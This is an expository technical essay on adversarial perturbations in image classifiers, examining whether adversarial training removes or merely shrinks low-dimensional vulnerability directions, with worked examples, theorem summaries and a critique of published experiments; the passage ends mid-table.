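# Whether adversarial training removes low-dimensional vulnerability directions or only shrinks them

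## Adversarial perturbations, subspaces and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have studied them mostly in image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice can alter which object the classifier predicts. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, trains the network on these perturbed images. Attackers can often find such perturbations using only a small fraction of the directions in which an image can vary. It is less clear what adversarial training does to those directions, and stating the question precisely requires some geometry.

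### Scores, boundaries and budgets

A digital image is a list of d numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, d is 3,072. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs that networks usually read at 224 by 224 pixels, d is 150,528. A classifier is a function that takes these d numbers, returns a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as partitioning the input space into regions, each with one label. The decision boundary is the set of points where regions with different labels meet. With only two classes, the classifier can return a single number f(x) that is positive for one class, negative for the other and zero on the boundary.

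The input gradient lists how fast the score increases as each pixel value increases while the others stay fixed. As a vector in d-dimensional space, it points in the direction in which the score increases fastest, so a short step in the opposite direction lowers the score fastest.

The size of a perturbation depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attacker's budget, ε, is the largest size allowed in a stated norm. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) takes the usual budgets from a public leaderboard of defended networks. They are ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and ℓ∞ 4/255 for ImageNet, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable, because a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an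 ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

A made-up example shows how small changes to many pixels can flip a prediction. A linear classifier whose weights are all either 0.01 or −0.01 gives a grey image of 10,000 pixels a score of 0.5. Lowering every pixel with a positive weight by 0.006 and raising every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount reduces the score by 0.00006 per pixel, or 0.6 in total. The score falls to −0.1, which flips the prediction. The perturbation has an ℓ∞ size of 0.006, about one and a half of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and an ℓ2 length of 0.6.

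Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) generalized the argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If n weights have average magnitude m, changing each pixel by ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. This requires choosing the sign of each change so that the contributions add up. If the signs are random in the example above, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.006, a hundredth as much. Real networks show the same contrast. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that the boundary is far from a typical image in most random directions but very close in some directions.

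### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

In a linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so one step is enough. A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, and a good attack has to keep recomputing it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to do this. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used it with an ℓ∞ budget, as follows:

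1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
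5. Go back to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

Each round computes xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a 0–255 pixel scale. An ℓ2 version steps along the gradient instead of its sign and, if the perturbation grows longer than ε, shortens it to length ε.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on unmodified images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst perturbation in the budget:

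min over θ of the average of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a large network, so PGD stands in for it. At every step the procedure attacks the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images that the attack produced. The attack therefore follows the network as it changes. A network that comes out of this process is an adversarially trained network; one that saw only unmodified images is a standard network.

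Adversarial training works better with worst-case perturbations than with random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on MNIST handwritten digits, using a single gradient-sign step instead of PGD to generate the perturbations. Their standard network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same maximum size instead, the error was still 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. But single-step perturbations can be too weak for training. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on them at larger budgets learned to handle those perturbations but had no resistance to PGD.

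Their own CIFAR-10 network, trained with PGD, classified 87.3% of unmodified images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. Later networks are considerably more robust. Bunzel compares 98 CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and their average accuracy under a standard battery of four attacks is 53.44%. The most robust of them classifies 93.6% of unmodified images correctly and 75.28% under attack, so perturbations within the usual budget still reduce its accuracy by about 18 points. The defence also lowers accuracy on unmodified images, where the 98 networks average about 7.6 points less than standard networks of the same or similar design.

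### Attacks confined to a subspace

All of these attacks are full-dimensional, meaning they can change every pixel value. In a subspace attack, the attacker can only add k fixed patterns to the image, in any amounts. The possible perturbations form a linear subspace V of dimension k.

The simplest case restricts the attacker to a set of pixels. If the attacker can change only 100 of the 10,000 pixels in the example above, each must change by 0.5 to bring the score down to zero. The perturbation then has ℓ2 length 5, compared with 0.5 for an attacker who can change every pixel. If those 100 pixels had zero weight, no change to them would lower the score. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, show that an attack can also be impossible with curved boundaries when the subspace is at right angles to the gradient.

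The patterns can also be smooth waves. The discrete cosine transform, used in JPEG compression, writes an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. An attacker who perturbs an ImageNet photograph using only the coarsest eighth of the waves in each direction has 28 × 28 waves in each of three colour channels, or 2,352 dimensions, and every perturbation varies smoothly across the image.

When k = 1, the attacker adds the same fixed pattern to every image and chooses only its strength and sign. A pattern that changes the prediction on many different images in this way is a universal perturbation.

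Attackers accept such limits mostly because many of them cannot compute a gradient. Someone attacking a commercial image-labelling service can send in images and read the answers, but cannot see the network's weights. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an early method that estimated the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, which takes 2d queries per step for an image with d pixel values. On ImageNet, that is about 300,000 queries per step. If a small subspace contains a perturbation that works, the attacker can search there and avoid most of those queries.

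*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) gives the clearest demonstration, with an attack called SimBA (Simple Black-box Attack). SimBA goes through the coordinates of an image in random order, where each coordinate is one colour of one pixel. It raises the value by 0.2 and checks the network's confidence in the original class. If the confidence has dropped, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries lowering the value, and if that fails too, it moves on to the next coordinate. Against a standard network, SimBA succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an average of 1,665 queries.

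That number is a count of queries, although Dohmatob and colleagues cite it as the number of coordinates that SimBA perturbs. Each query tests one coordinate, so an average attack tested at most about 1.1% of the 150,528 coordinates and changed fewer than it tested. Changing n coordinates by 0.2 each gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.2√n, so the reported average length of 3.98 corresponds to roughly 400 changed coordinates. If anything, the corrected figure strengthens the case for low-dimensional vulnerability.

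However, SimBA draws a new random set of coordinates for each image. Its success means that a small random subspace usually contains a perturbation that works for that image, not that a few fixed directions work across images. Its changes are also concentrated. A step of 0.2 is about thirteen times the usual ℓ∞ budget for ImageNet, so adversarial training at that budget does not include changes of this kind.

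Fixed subspaces can work well too, if the attacker picks them with some knowledge of images. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, gave an attack full access to a standard ImageNet network but let it use only smooth waves:

| Dimensions available | Share of images on which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% |
| 2,352 | 100% |
| 588 | 95.5% |
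| 147 | 56% |

With 2,352 dimensions, the perturbations had a mean squared size 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, so they were about 1.6 times as long. In a linear classifier, a random subspace with the same share of the dimensions, one in 64, would typically require perturbations eight times as long. The smooth waves are therefore far better than a random choice. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, confirmed that the advantage comes from the low frequencies and not merely from having fewer dimensions to search. For attackers who can only query the model, the same restriction cut the number of queries by a factor of two to four.

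Recent attacks still search for perturbations within low-dimensional subspaces. The 2025 attack by Reza and colleagues samples its trial perturbations from the low-frequency components of the discrete cosine transform. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) describes searching within a low-rank subspace to make gradient estimates more accurate.

### Shrinking, removal and replacement

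Standard networks have small sets of directions along which perturbations are unusually effective at fooling them. Adversarial training aims to make a network resist all perturbations within the budget, without singling out these directions, so any effect on them is a by-product.

A perturbation in a subspace is also a perturbation in the full space, so if no full-space attack of size ε can change a prediction, no subspace attack of size ε in the same norm can either. Making a network more robust to attacks of size ε therefore lowers the upper bound on the success rate of every subspace attack of that size. It is unclear how often subspace attacks succeed within that bound, and even less clear how often they succeed at larger sizes, which the training objective does not cover.

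Suppose that perturbations of length 1 along twenty particular directions fool a standard network on 60% of images, while perturbations of the same length along twenty random directions fool it on 2%. (These figures are invented.) If adversarial training only shrinks the vulnerability, the original twenty might again reach 60%, but only at length 3, with random directions still doing far worse at that length. Removal would mean that the twenty now fool the network no better than any twenty random directions. Replacement would mean that the old directions lose their effect while a different small set becomes as effective as they were. Some of the old directions may also survive while new ones join them.

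Before considering any data, there are arguments for both shrinking and removal. Adversarial training could merely shrink the vulnerability because the objective only requires correct predictions within ε. A network can satisfy it by moving the decision boundary slightly beyond ε in its most vulnerable directions, even if they remain the most vulnerable. Training could instead remove these directions because PGD follows the directions in which the loss rises fastest. It will exploit a shared weakness on image after image, and the weight updates will reduce that weakness until it is no worse than the rest. The same updates could just as well shift the sensitivity to other directions.

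A few directions may also fail to describe all the perturbations an attack can find. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image and found high-loss perturbations nearly at right angles to one another. Some pointed away from the gradient at the original image, and the perturbations aligned less with that gradient overall as they grew. The researchers concluded that a subspace view does not fully capture the variety of attacks. So even if adversarial training removed a few vulnerable directions, many adversarial perturbations that no small subspace contains could remain.

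To tell these outcomes apart, an experimenter has to measure the fooling rate (the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack can change) at several perturbation budgets, not only the one used in training, and make the same measurements on random subspaces of equal dimension. The experimenter also has to search again for vulnerable directions in the adversarially trained network, because testing only the old ones cannot show whether training removed the vulnerable directions or replaced them with new ones.

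## How margin and gradient alignment set the fooling rate

How far an attacker must push an input within a subspace depends mainly on the input's distance from the decision boundary and on how much of the gradient lies inside the subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues proved theorems that bound the fooling rate in these terms. Experimenters can measure the quantities involved, so they can use the theorems to quantify shrinking, removal and replacement.

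### Fooling rate, margin and alignment

The theorems concern two-class classifiers with a single score f(x). The attacker starts from an input with a positive score and tries to bring the score down to zero. Attacks in the other direction work the same way, with −f in place of f. The fooling rate of a subspace V at budget ε is

FR(V; ε) = P( f(X + v) ≤ 0 for some v in V with ‖v‖ ≤ ε | f(X) > 0 )

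where X is a random input and ‖v‖ is the ℓ2 length of v. The definition compares the classifier's prediction before and after the perturbation, so the true label plays no part. It also assumes the best possible attacker. A real attack may miss perturbations that exist, so its success rate can only underestimate FR(V; ε).

The margin of an input x with a positive score is m(x) = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, the score divided by the length of its gradient. If the score is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of distance in the steepest direction, the margin is 0.5. The margin equals the distance to the decision boundary for a linear classifier, and otherwise estimates that distance by assuming the gradient stays the same as at x.

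The unit gradient η(x) is the gradient divided by its length. The alignment of x with V is ‖Π_V η(x)‖, where Π_V is the orthogonal projection onto V. An alignment of 1 means that V contains the gradient, and 0 means that V is at right angles to it. At 0.5, the steepest slope within V is half the steepest slope overall.

### Linear classifiers

Let f(x) = wᵀx − b, where w has length 1. The gradient is w at every input and the margin is simply f(x). A perturbation v in V changes the score by wᵀv, and only the part of w inside V contributes to that product. The attacker does best by moving straight against Π_V w, which lowers the score by ε‖Π_V w‖. Writing α for the alignment ‖Π_V w‖, the attack succeeds exactly when m(x) ≤ αε, so

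FR(V; ε) = P( m(X) ≤ αε | f(X) > 0 ).

The distance to the boundary within V is therefore m(x)/α. If the alignment is 0.1, the necessary perturbation is ten times as long as m(x), and if the alignment is zero, no perturbation in V reaches the boundary, however large it is.

A random k-dimensional subspace has an alignment close to √(k/d). For any t between 0 and √(k/d), the alignment is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²d/2). Dohmatob and colleagues give an example with inputs drawn from a standard normal distribution and a boundary through the origin. A typical input has length √d, while its distance to the boundary is the absolute value of a single standard normal number. The attacker gets k = √d random directions and a budget of ε = d^(1/4). The alignment α is about d^(−1/4), so αε is about 1, and the fooling rate is the probability that a standard normal number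 lies between −1 and 1, which is about 68%.

When d = 10,000, the attacker has 100 directions and a budget of 10, and a typical input has length 100. A perturbation a tenth as long as the input changes about two thirds of the positive predictions, even though the directions are chosen without any knowledge of the classifier. An attacker who could use all 10,000 dimensions would reach the same rate with a budget of 1.

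Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) had already derived this square-root law for individual inputs, with upper and lower bounds, in *Robustness of classifiers*. In a random k-dimensional subspace, a linear classifier's boundary distance is √(d/k) times the full-space distance, up to factors that do not depend on d. These factors allow a wide range for a single random direction but are close to 1 when k is about 250 or more. The law also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. When k is large and equal to 1% of d, the paper's condition requires the boundary's radius of curvature to be roughly 500 times the boundary distance.

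This scaling depends on the norm, which matters because many adversarially trained networks use ℓ∞ budgets. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, worked out the linear case for any ℓp norm with p above 1. In random subspaces, an attack's success depends on ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The factor multiplying ε is therefore the square root of k/d for ℓ2 and k/d for ℓ∞. In the earlier example, where the attacker can change only 100 of 10,000 pixels, the perturbation needs to be ten times as large in ℓ2 but a hundred times as large in ℓ∞.

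Godfrey and colleagues checked the formula with PGD attacks on standard networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Once they rescaled the budget, the success curves for different subspace dimensions nearly coincided. They tested only random subspaces and no adversarially trained networks, so their formula is a baseline for judging chosen directions.

### Dominant gradient directions

A neural network's gradient and its alignment with V vary from input to input. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace (α, δ)-viable if the alignment is at least α for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the positive inputs. For example, a (0.5, 0.1)-viable subspace captures at least half the gradient's length on at least 90% of positive inputs. If V is random, 1 − δ is instead the minimum probability of such an alignment over random choices of both subspace and input.

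Dohmatob and colleagues point out that the span of all the gradients is always a viable subspace. It is (1, 0)-viable because it contains every gradient. For a linear classifier, this span is a single line. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, is linear on each of many separate pieces of the input space. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units, and each piece can have its own gradient. The gradients may then span the whole input space, in which case the span does not help to find a small subspace.

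The dominant gradient directions give a smaller one. Let Σ be the average of ηηᵀ over the positive inputs, a d × d matrix. Its top k eigenvectors span the k-dimensional subspace with the highest average squared alignment, and that average is the spectral share s_k, the sum of the k largest eigenvalues. Theorem 1 converts this average into a statement about most inputs. For any α below √s_k, the subspace is (α, δ)-viable with

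δ = (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

To prove this, suppose a share q of the inputs have an alignment below α. Their squared alignments are below α², and the others are at most 1, so the average squared alignment is at most (1 − q) + qα². This average equals s_k, so rearranging gives q ≤ (1 − s_k)/(1 − α²).

If s_k = 0.8 and α = 0.5, then δ = 0.2/0.75, or about 0.27, so at least 73% of inputs have an alignment of 0.5 or more. Raising the required alignment to 0.8 reduces the guarantee to 44% of inputs. Even 0.5 is high compared with chance, since twenty random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10 have an alignment of about 0.08.

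### Bounds for curved classifiers

Good alignment at x makes the score fall quickly at the start of a step within V, but the score may stop falling before it reaches zero. Theorems 3 and 5 each add an assumption about how much the gradient can change along the step.

Theorem 3 assumes that the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the attacker moves a distance ε inside V, against the projected gradient, the new point x′ satisfies

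f(x′) ≤ f(x) − ε‖Π_V ∇f(x)‖ + Lε²/2.

The middle term is the fall that a linear classifier would show, and the last term is the most that curvature can take back. Now suppose that the alignment is at least α, the gradient has length at least β, and the budget is no larger than αβ/L. Curvature can then cancel at most half of the fall, and the attack succeeds whenever m(x) ≤ αε/2. Let γ be the largest share of inputs whose gradient may be shorter than β. Subtracting the inputs that may fail either requirement gives

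FR(V; ε) ≥ P( m(X) ≤ αε/2 | f(X) > 0 ) − δ − γ, for ε ≤ αβ/L.

For a random subspace, the left-hand side is the average fooling rate over the choice of V.

To continue the worked case, let α = 0.5 and δ = 0.27, and suppose 5% of inputs have gradients that are too short. If 90% of inputs have a margin of 0.5 or less and a budget of 2 is within the limit, the fooling rate at that budget is at least 90 − 27 − 5 = 58%. Viability guarantees a slope inside V, L limits how quickly that slope can disappear, and β ensures that it is steep enough to outweigh the curvature.

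The limit on the budget is necessary. Suppose the negative region is a disc of radius 1 around the origin of a plane, and the attacker can move only horizontally. At the point (3, 2), the gradient of f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2 has an alignment of 0.83 with the horizontal. The margin is about 1.7, so a linear estimate puts the boundary about 2 units away horizontally. But every horizontal move stays at height 2 and misses the disc.

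Theorem 3 does not suit ReLU networks, whose gradient jumps from one linear piece to the next. Theorem 5 instead assumes that the gradient changes by at most θ anywhere within a distance R of the input. Over a step of length ε, these changes can cancel at most θε of the fall in the score. As long as α is larger than θ/β and ε is no larger than R, the result is

FR(V; ε) ≥ P( m(X) ≤ (α − θ/β)ε | f(X) > 0 ) − δ − γ.

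If the gradient varies by a tenth of its minimum length, an alignment of 0.5 counts as 0.4. With no variation, the formula reduces to the linear case.

Dohmatob and colleagues prove that very wide ReLU networks with random weights in all but the last layer meet these conditions. At initialization, the margins of such networks stay below a fixed constant, while a typical input has length √d. A subspace that aligns well with the gradient on most inputs therefore contains successful perturbations about √d times shorter than the input, or about 55 times shorter for CIFAR-10 images. The proof also covers two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their random starting values during training.

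It does not cover fully trained networks or problems with more than two classes. For the networks discussed here, the bounds are therefore a guide to what to measure, although they held in the researchers' experiments, including on an adversarially trained network. The near-linear assumption may fit adversarially trained networks better than standard ones, since *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that adversarial training flattens the boundary.

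### Shrinking, removal and replacement as measurements

If curvature is small, an attack within the subspace V succeeds roughly when the margin is at most the alignment times the budget. Adversarial training can lower the fooling rate in V by raising the margin, lowering the alignment, or both.

In pure shrinking, every margin grows by the same factor c, and the gradient directions and the spectral share s_k do not change. For every subspace, including random ones, the fooling rate at budget cε then equals the old fooling rate at ε.

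Removal lowers s_k towards k/d. This is the minimum because the eigenvalues of Σ add up to 1, so the largest k must add up to at least k/d. They add up to exactly k/d when the gradients are spread evenly across all directions. An estimate from a limited sample has a higher minimum. With 1,000 gradients, at most 1,000 eigenvalues are nonzero, so the top 100 make up at least 10% of the total even if 100/d is far smaller. Measuring alignment on inputs that weren't used to compute the eigenvectors avoids this bias.

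If adversarial training replaces the standard network's dominant directions with others, s_k stays high when computed from the adversarially trained network's own gradients, but those gradients align only weakly with the standard network's dominant directions.

An invented example shows the differences. Let d = 10,000 and k = 100. Suppose every gradient of a standard network has an alignment of 0.9 with the network's 100 dominant directions, so s_k = 0.81, and the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2. A random set of 100 directions has an alignment of about 0.1. Adversarial training then triples every margin, and its effect on the alignment depends on the outcome. "Old" directions are the dominant directions of the standard network, and "new" directions are those of the trained network.

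| Outcome and budget | 100 old directions | 100 new directions | 100 random directions | All 10,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, ε = 1 | 45% | – | 5% | 50% |
| Shrinking, ε = 1 | 15% | 15% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Shrinking, ε = 3 | 45% | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Removal, ε = 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 17% |
| Removal, ε = 3 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Replacement, ε = 1 | 1.7% | 15% | 1.7% | 17% |
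| Replacement, ε = 3 | 5% | 45% | 5% | 50% |

Accuracy under full-dimensional attack (last column), which robustness comparisons usually report, cannot distinguish the three outcomes because it is the same for all of them. A lower fooling rate in the old directions is not enough either, since the rate falls in every case at ε = 1. Comparing the old directions with random ones is more informative. After shrinking, the old directions still fool the model nine times as often as random ones, as they did before training, whereas after removal they do so no more often than random ones.

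Real networks may show a mixture of shrinking and removal. If the margins tripled and the alignment fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the boundary distance within V would grow by a factor of 3 from the margin and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 from the change in gradient direction, or 5.4 in total. The spectral share would fall from 0.81 to 0.25, still far above the 0.01 of complete removal. Reporting the two factors separately is more useful than assigning such a result to one category.

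Adversarial training cannot remove the dominant direction of a linear classifier. The gradient is w at every input, so the line through w has an alignment of 1 and s₁ = 1, however the classifier is trained. With several classes, the relevant gradients are differences between the classes' weight vectors. For ten classes, these differences fit into nine dimensions, so s₉ = 1. Removing a dominant direction therefore requires a nonlinear classifier, whose gradients can point in different directions at different inputs.

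Training can still turn w, but does not always. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when a flat boundary can separate two classes, standard training of a linear classifier converges to the weight direction that leaves the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest training example. Li, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that ℓ2 adversarial training converges to the same direction if the budget is smaller than that distance. Their classifiers have no offset b, so the same direction also means the same boundary. Adversarial training converges to it much faster, but in the limit leaves the classifier as vulnerable as standard training does.

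With other norms, the final direction can change. For an ℓ∞ budget, the optimization problem that Li and colleagues derive adds a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which discourages spreading weight thinly over many pixels. Adversarial training can therefore replace one direction with another, but the new direction is still fully aligned with the gradient at every input.

### Four cautions

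Gradient length is a poor measure of robustness. Multiplying f by 10 makes every gradient ten times as long without moving the boundary or changing any fooling rate. The margin and the unit gradient also stay the same, because the factor cancels. If an adversarially trained network has shorter gradients than a standard one, the difference may only reflect the scale of its scores. Margins are better for comparing networks, and measured boundary distances are better still.

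Low alignment does not generally prove that a subspace is safe. Theorems 3 and 5 are lower bounds: they show that some attacks must succeed, not that others must fail. Theorem 4 gives an upper bound, but only for a convex f, one that never dips below any of its tangents. If the alignment with V is at most α̃ at every positive input, then

FR(V; ε) ≤ P( m(X) ≤ α̃ε | f(X) > 0 ).

This works because convexity prevents a step within V from lowering the score by more than the initial slope predicts. Even in the convex case, a low average such as s_k is not enough, because the requirement applies to every positive input.

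Without convexity, small perturbations within a subspace can change the prediction even when the subspace has zero alignment with the gradient. An example is f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + x₁ − 50x₂² at the origin, where the margin is 1 and the gradient points along x₁, so the x₂ axis has zero alignment with it. Yet moving about 0.14 along x₂ brings the score to zero, because the score curves sharply downwards in that direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that if the boundary curves strongly enough towards most inputs along the same set of directions, one small perturbation from that set changes most predictions. Their theorem makes no assumption about the gradients' directions, so evidence that adversarial training lowered s_k would not show whether curvature still makes a few directions effective.

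The matrix Σ can be computed with or without subtracting the average unit gradient, and the two versions can give very different results. Dohmatob and colleagues call Σ a covariance matrix and subtract the average in their experiments. But their proof of Theorem 1 sets the average squared alignment equal to a sum of eigenvalues, which requires the uncentred matrix, the average of ηηᵀ. For a linear classifier, every unit gradient equals the average, so subtracting it leaves a matrix of zeros and removes the one direction that every input shares.

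Centring causes the same problem when the gradients share a direction only partly. Suppose each unit gradient is 0.6 times a common direction u plus 0.8 times a random direction at right angles to it. The uncentred matrix has an eigenvalue of 0.36 for u, far above all the others in a high-dimensional space. After centring, the eigenvalue for u is zero and u ranks last. A high spectral share from a centred matrix still proves that the subspace is viable, because subtracting the average can only lower the average squared length of the projections, but a low share does not rule this out, since the average gradient may account for most of the shared vulnerability. If only one of two experiments centres its gradients, a drop in s_k between them could come entirely from the centring.

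Finally, the test needs the dominant directions of both the standard and the adversarially trained network. Testing only the standard network's directions cannot show whether the vulnerability was removed or moved to new directions. If only the adversarially trained network's directions are tested and a small set of them captures its gradients, the vulnerability may have shrunk but survived in the old directions, or it may have moved to new ones.

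### The ceiling from full-dimensional attacks

The upper bound from full-dimensional attacks holds for every classifier, whatever its curvature or training. Any perturbation in V is also open to a full-dimensional attacker with the same budget, so

FR(V; ε) ≤ FR(ℝᵈ; ε).

The argument works for any norm if both sides use the same one. It also implies that the fooling rate never falls when the attacker gets a larger budget or a subspace that contains the old one.

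This upper limit does little to show whether adversarial training shrank the old directions or removed them. In the invented example, full-dimensional attacks succeed on 17% of inputs at ε = 1. The fooling rate in the old directions could be 15% if they only shrank or 1.7% if they were removed, and both rates are within the limit.

The ceiling also rises with the budget. Experimenters who test subspace attacks beyond the training budget therefore have to measure the full-dimensional rate separately at the larger budget and compare against it.

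Robustness within the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, 8/255, guarantees robustness only to small ℓ2 perturbations. A perturbation with an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 cannot change any pixel value by more than 8/255, so the guarantee covers it. But 8/255 is about 0.03, or about a sixteenth of the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Between those two lengths, a perturbation concentrated on a few pixels can exceed the ℓ∞ limit, in which case the guarantee does not cover it.

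The ceiling is also uncertain in practice, because FR(ℝᵈ; ε) is defined by the best possible attack and PGD only approximates it. When PGD fails on an image, a successful perturbation may still exist, and searching only a well-chosen subspace may make it easier to find. The measured subspace fooling rate can therefore exceed the measured full-dimensional rate without contradicting the inequality. If it does, the full-dimensional attack was too weak, and the network is less robust than its reported accuracy under attack suggested.

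## Fooling rates measured in random and gradient subspaces

Dohmatob and colleagues ran the most direct test of how adversarial training changes a subspace's fooling rate. They attacked several small networks inside chosen subspaces, trained one of the networks adversarially, and report that this training lowered the fooling rate slightly. However, they made this comparison in random subspaces, where shrinking, removing and replacing vulnerability directions all give the same average result.

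### Attacks on standard networks

The main network was a LeNet, a small image classifier from the 1990s. MNIST images have 28 × 28 grey pixels, so d is 784. The theorems cover only two classes, so the researchers kept only the digits 0 and 8. They report a dataset of 20,000 images, although MNIST has only about 13,700 images of those two digits. They drew random subspaces of several different dimensions, ran PGD inside each one and recorded the share of predictions that changed as the ℓ2 budget grew. They averaged the results over five runs with different starting weights.

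They ran the same attacks on a pair of two-layer networks, each with 100 hidden units, using simulated inputs. One network kept its random initial weights, and only the last layer of the other was trained.

Next to each measured curve, the researchers plotted the lower bound from Theorem 5 in its linear form, which assumes the gradient does not vary. A trained LeNet is not linear, so the theorem does not guarantee this bound. The comparison therefore tests the bound empirically, and the measured fooling rate was above it in every case.

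Dohmatob and colleagues attributed the gap between the bound and the measured fooling rates to the bound's reliance on first-order information about the network. The guarantee for random subspaces is also loose at small dimensions. In 784 dimensions, 100 random directions typically have an alignment of 0.36 with a gradient, but Lemma 1 guarantees only 0.26 with 96% probability. For ten random directions, the typical alignment is 0.11, and the lemma guarantees only 0.013 at the same confidence. A bound based on 0.013 is nearly useless, even if attacks in ten dimensions often succeed.

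For the gradient subspace, the researchers computed unit gradients at 1,000 random examples, subtracted their average, and took the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Subtracting the average can hide a direction that all inputs share. The researchers used this single vector (k = 1) to attack separate test images. In each network the largest eigenvalue was far above the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the budget. The paper again describes its data inconsistently. According to the main text, the setting was the same as for the random subspaces, but the appendix mentions ten problems that each separate one digit from the other nine.

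Dohmatob and colleagues infer from the large top eigenvalue that its eigenvector is a viable attack direction. This inference depends on the size of the eigenvalue itself, and a wide gap to the next one is not enough. In 784 dimensions, an eigenvalue of 0.05 would be about 40 times the average of the others, yet Theorem 1 would guarantee an alignment of 0.1 on only 4% of inputs. The measured fooling rates are better evidence, because a direction estimated from one set of images changed the network's predictions on others.

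The researchers also attacked a ResNet, a deeper type of network, on CIFAR-10, and the bounds held there too. They do not explain how they reduced the ten classes to two, and they do not describe an adversarially trained version of this network.

### The adversarially trained LeNet

The adversarially trained network, another LeNet on MNIST, first appears in the 2023 version of the paper. In the 2022 version, Dohmatob and colleagues attacked only standard and randomly initialized networks, using a single gradient-sign step instead of PGD.

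The lower bounds also held for the adversarially trained LeNet. Dohmatob and colleagues write that adversarial training "slightly helps to slightly decrease the fooling rate" in random subspaces, compared with the standard LeNet. They don't discuss the difference further, and they plot the fooling rates as curves without stating values in the text.

A slight decrease in the fooling rate can accompany a small or a large increase in the margins, depending on the budget. Suppose a standard network's margins are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and adversarial training doubles them all. If the alignment times the budget is 0.1, the fooling rate falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the product is 1, the rate falls from 50% to 25%, and if it is 4, the rate is 100% both before and after. The rate changes little at very small and very large budgets, even though every attack now needs twice the budget. It would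 be more informative to report how much the budget has to grow to reach the same fooling rate as before, which is the horizontal gap between the curves of fooling rate against budget.

The paper also omits the budget and norm used in adversarial training, so it is impossible to tell which attacks were within the range that the training covered. It also doesn't report how robust the network became to full-dimensional attacks. If the training barely worked, one would expect only a slight decrease.

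The main omission on the question of removal is an analysis of gradients. Dohmatob and colleagues do not compare eigenvalues before and after adversarial training, and they do not report using the standard network's top eigenvector to attack the adversarially trained one. Either measurement would have been better evidence about removal than the random subspaces. The experiment also covers only one small network on an easy dataset, so its results may not hold for the far larger robust networks that researchers now train for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

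### Trading dimensions for budget

To interpret the LeNet comparison, we need to know what determines whether an attack in a random subspace succeeds. Fawzi and colleagues tested their square-root law on four standard networks. For each of 1,000 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the prediction, once in the full space and once in a random subspace drawn for that image. They divided the ratio of the subspace length to the full-space length by the law's prediction, √(d/k), so a result of 1 means perfect agreement. The table gives the averages and standard deviations.

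| Network and data | k = d/4 | k = d/16 | k = d/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.01 ± 0.12 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.02 ± 0.07 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
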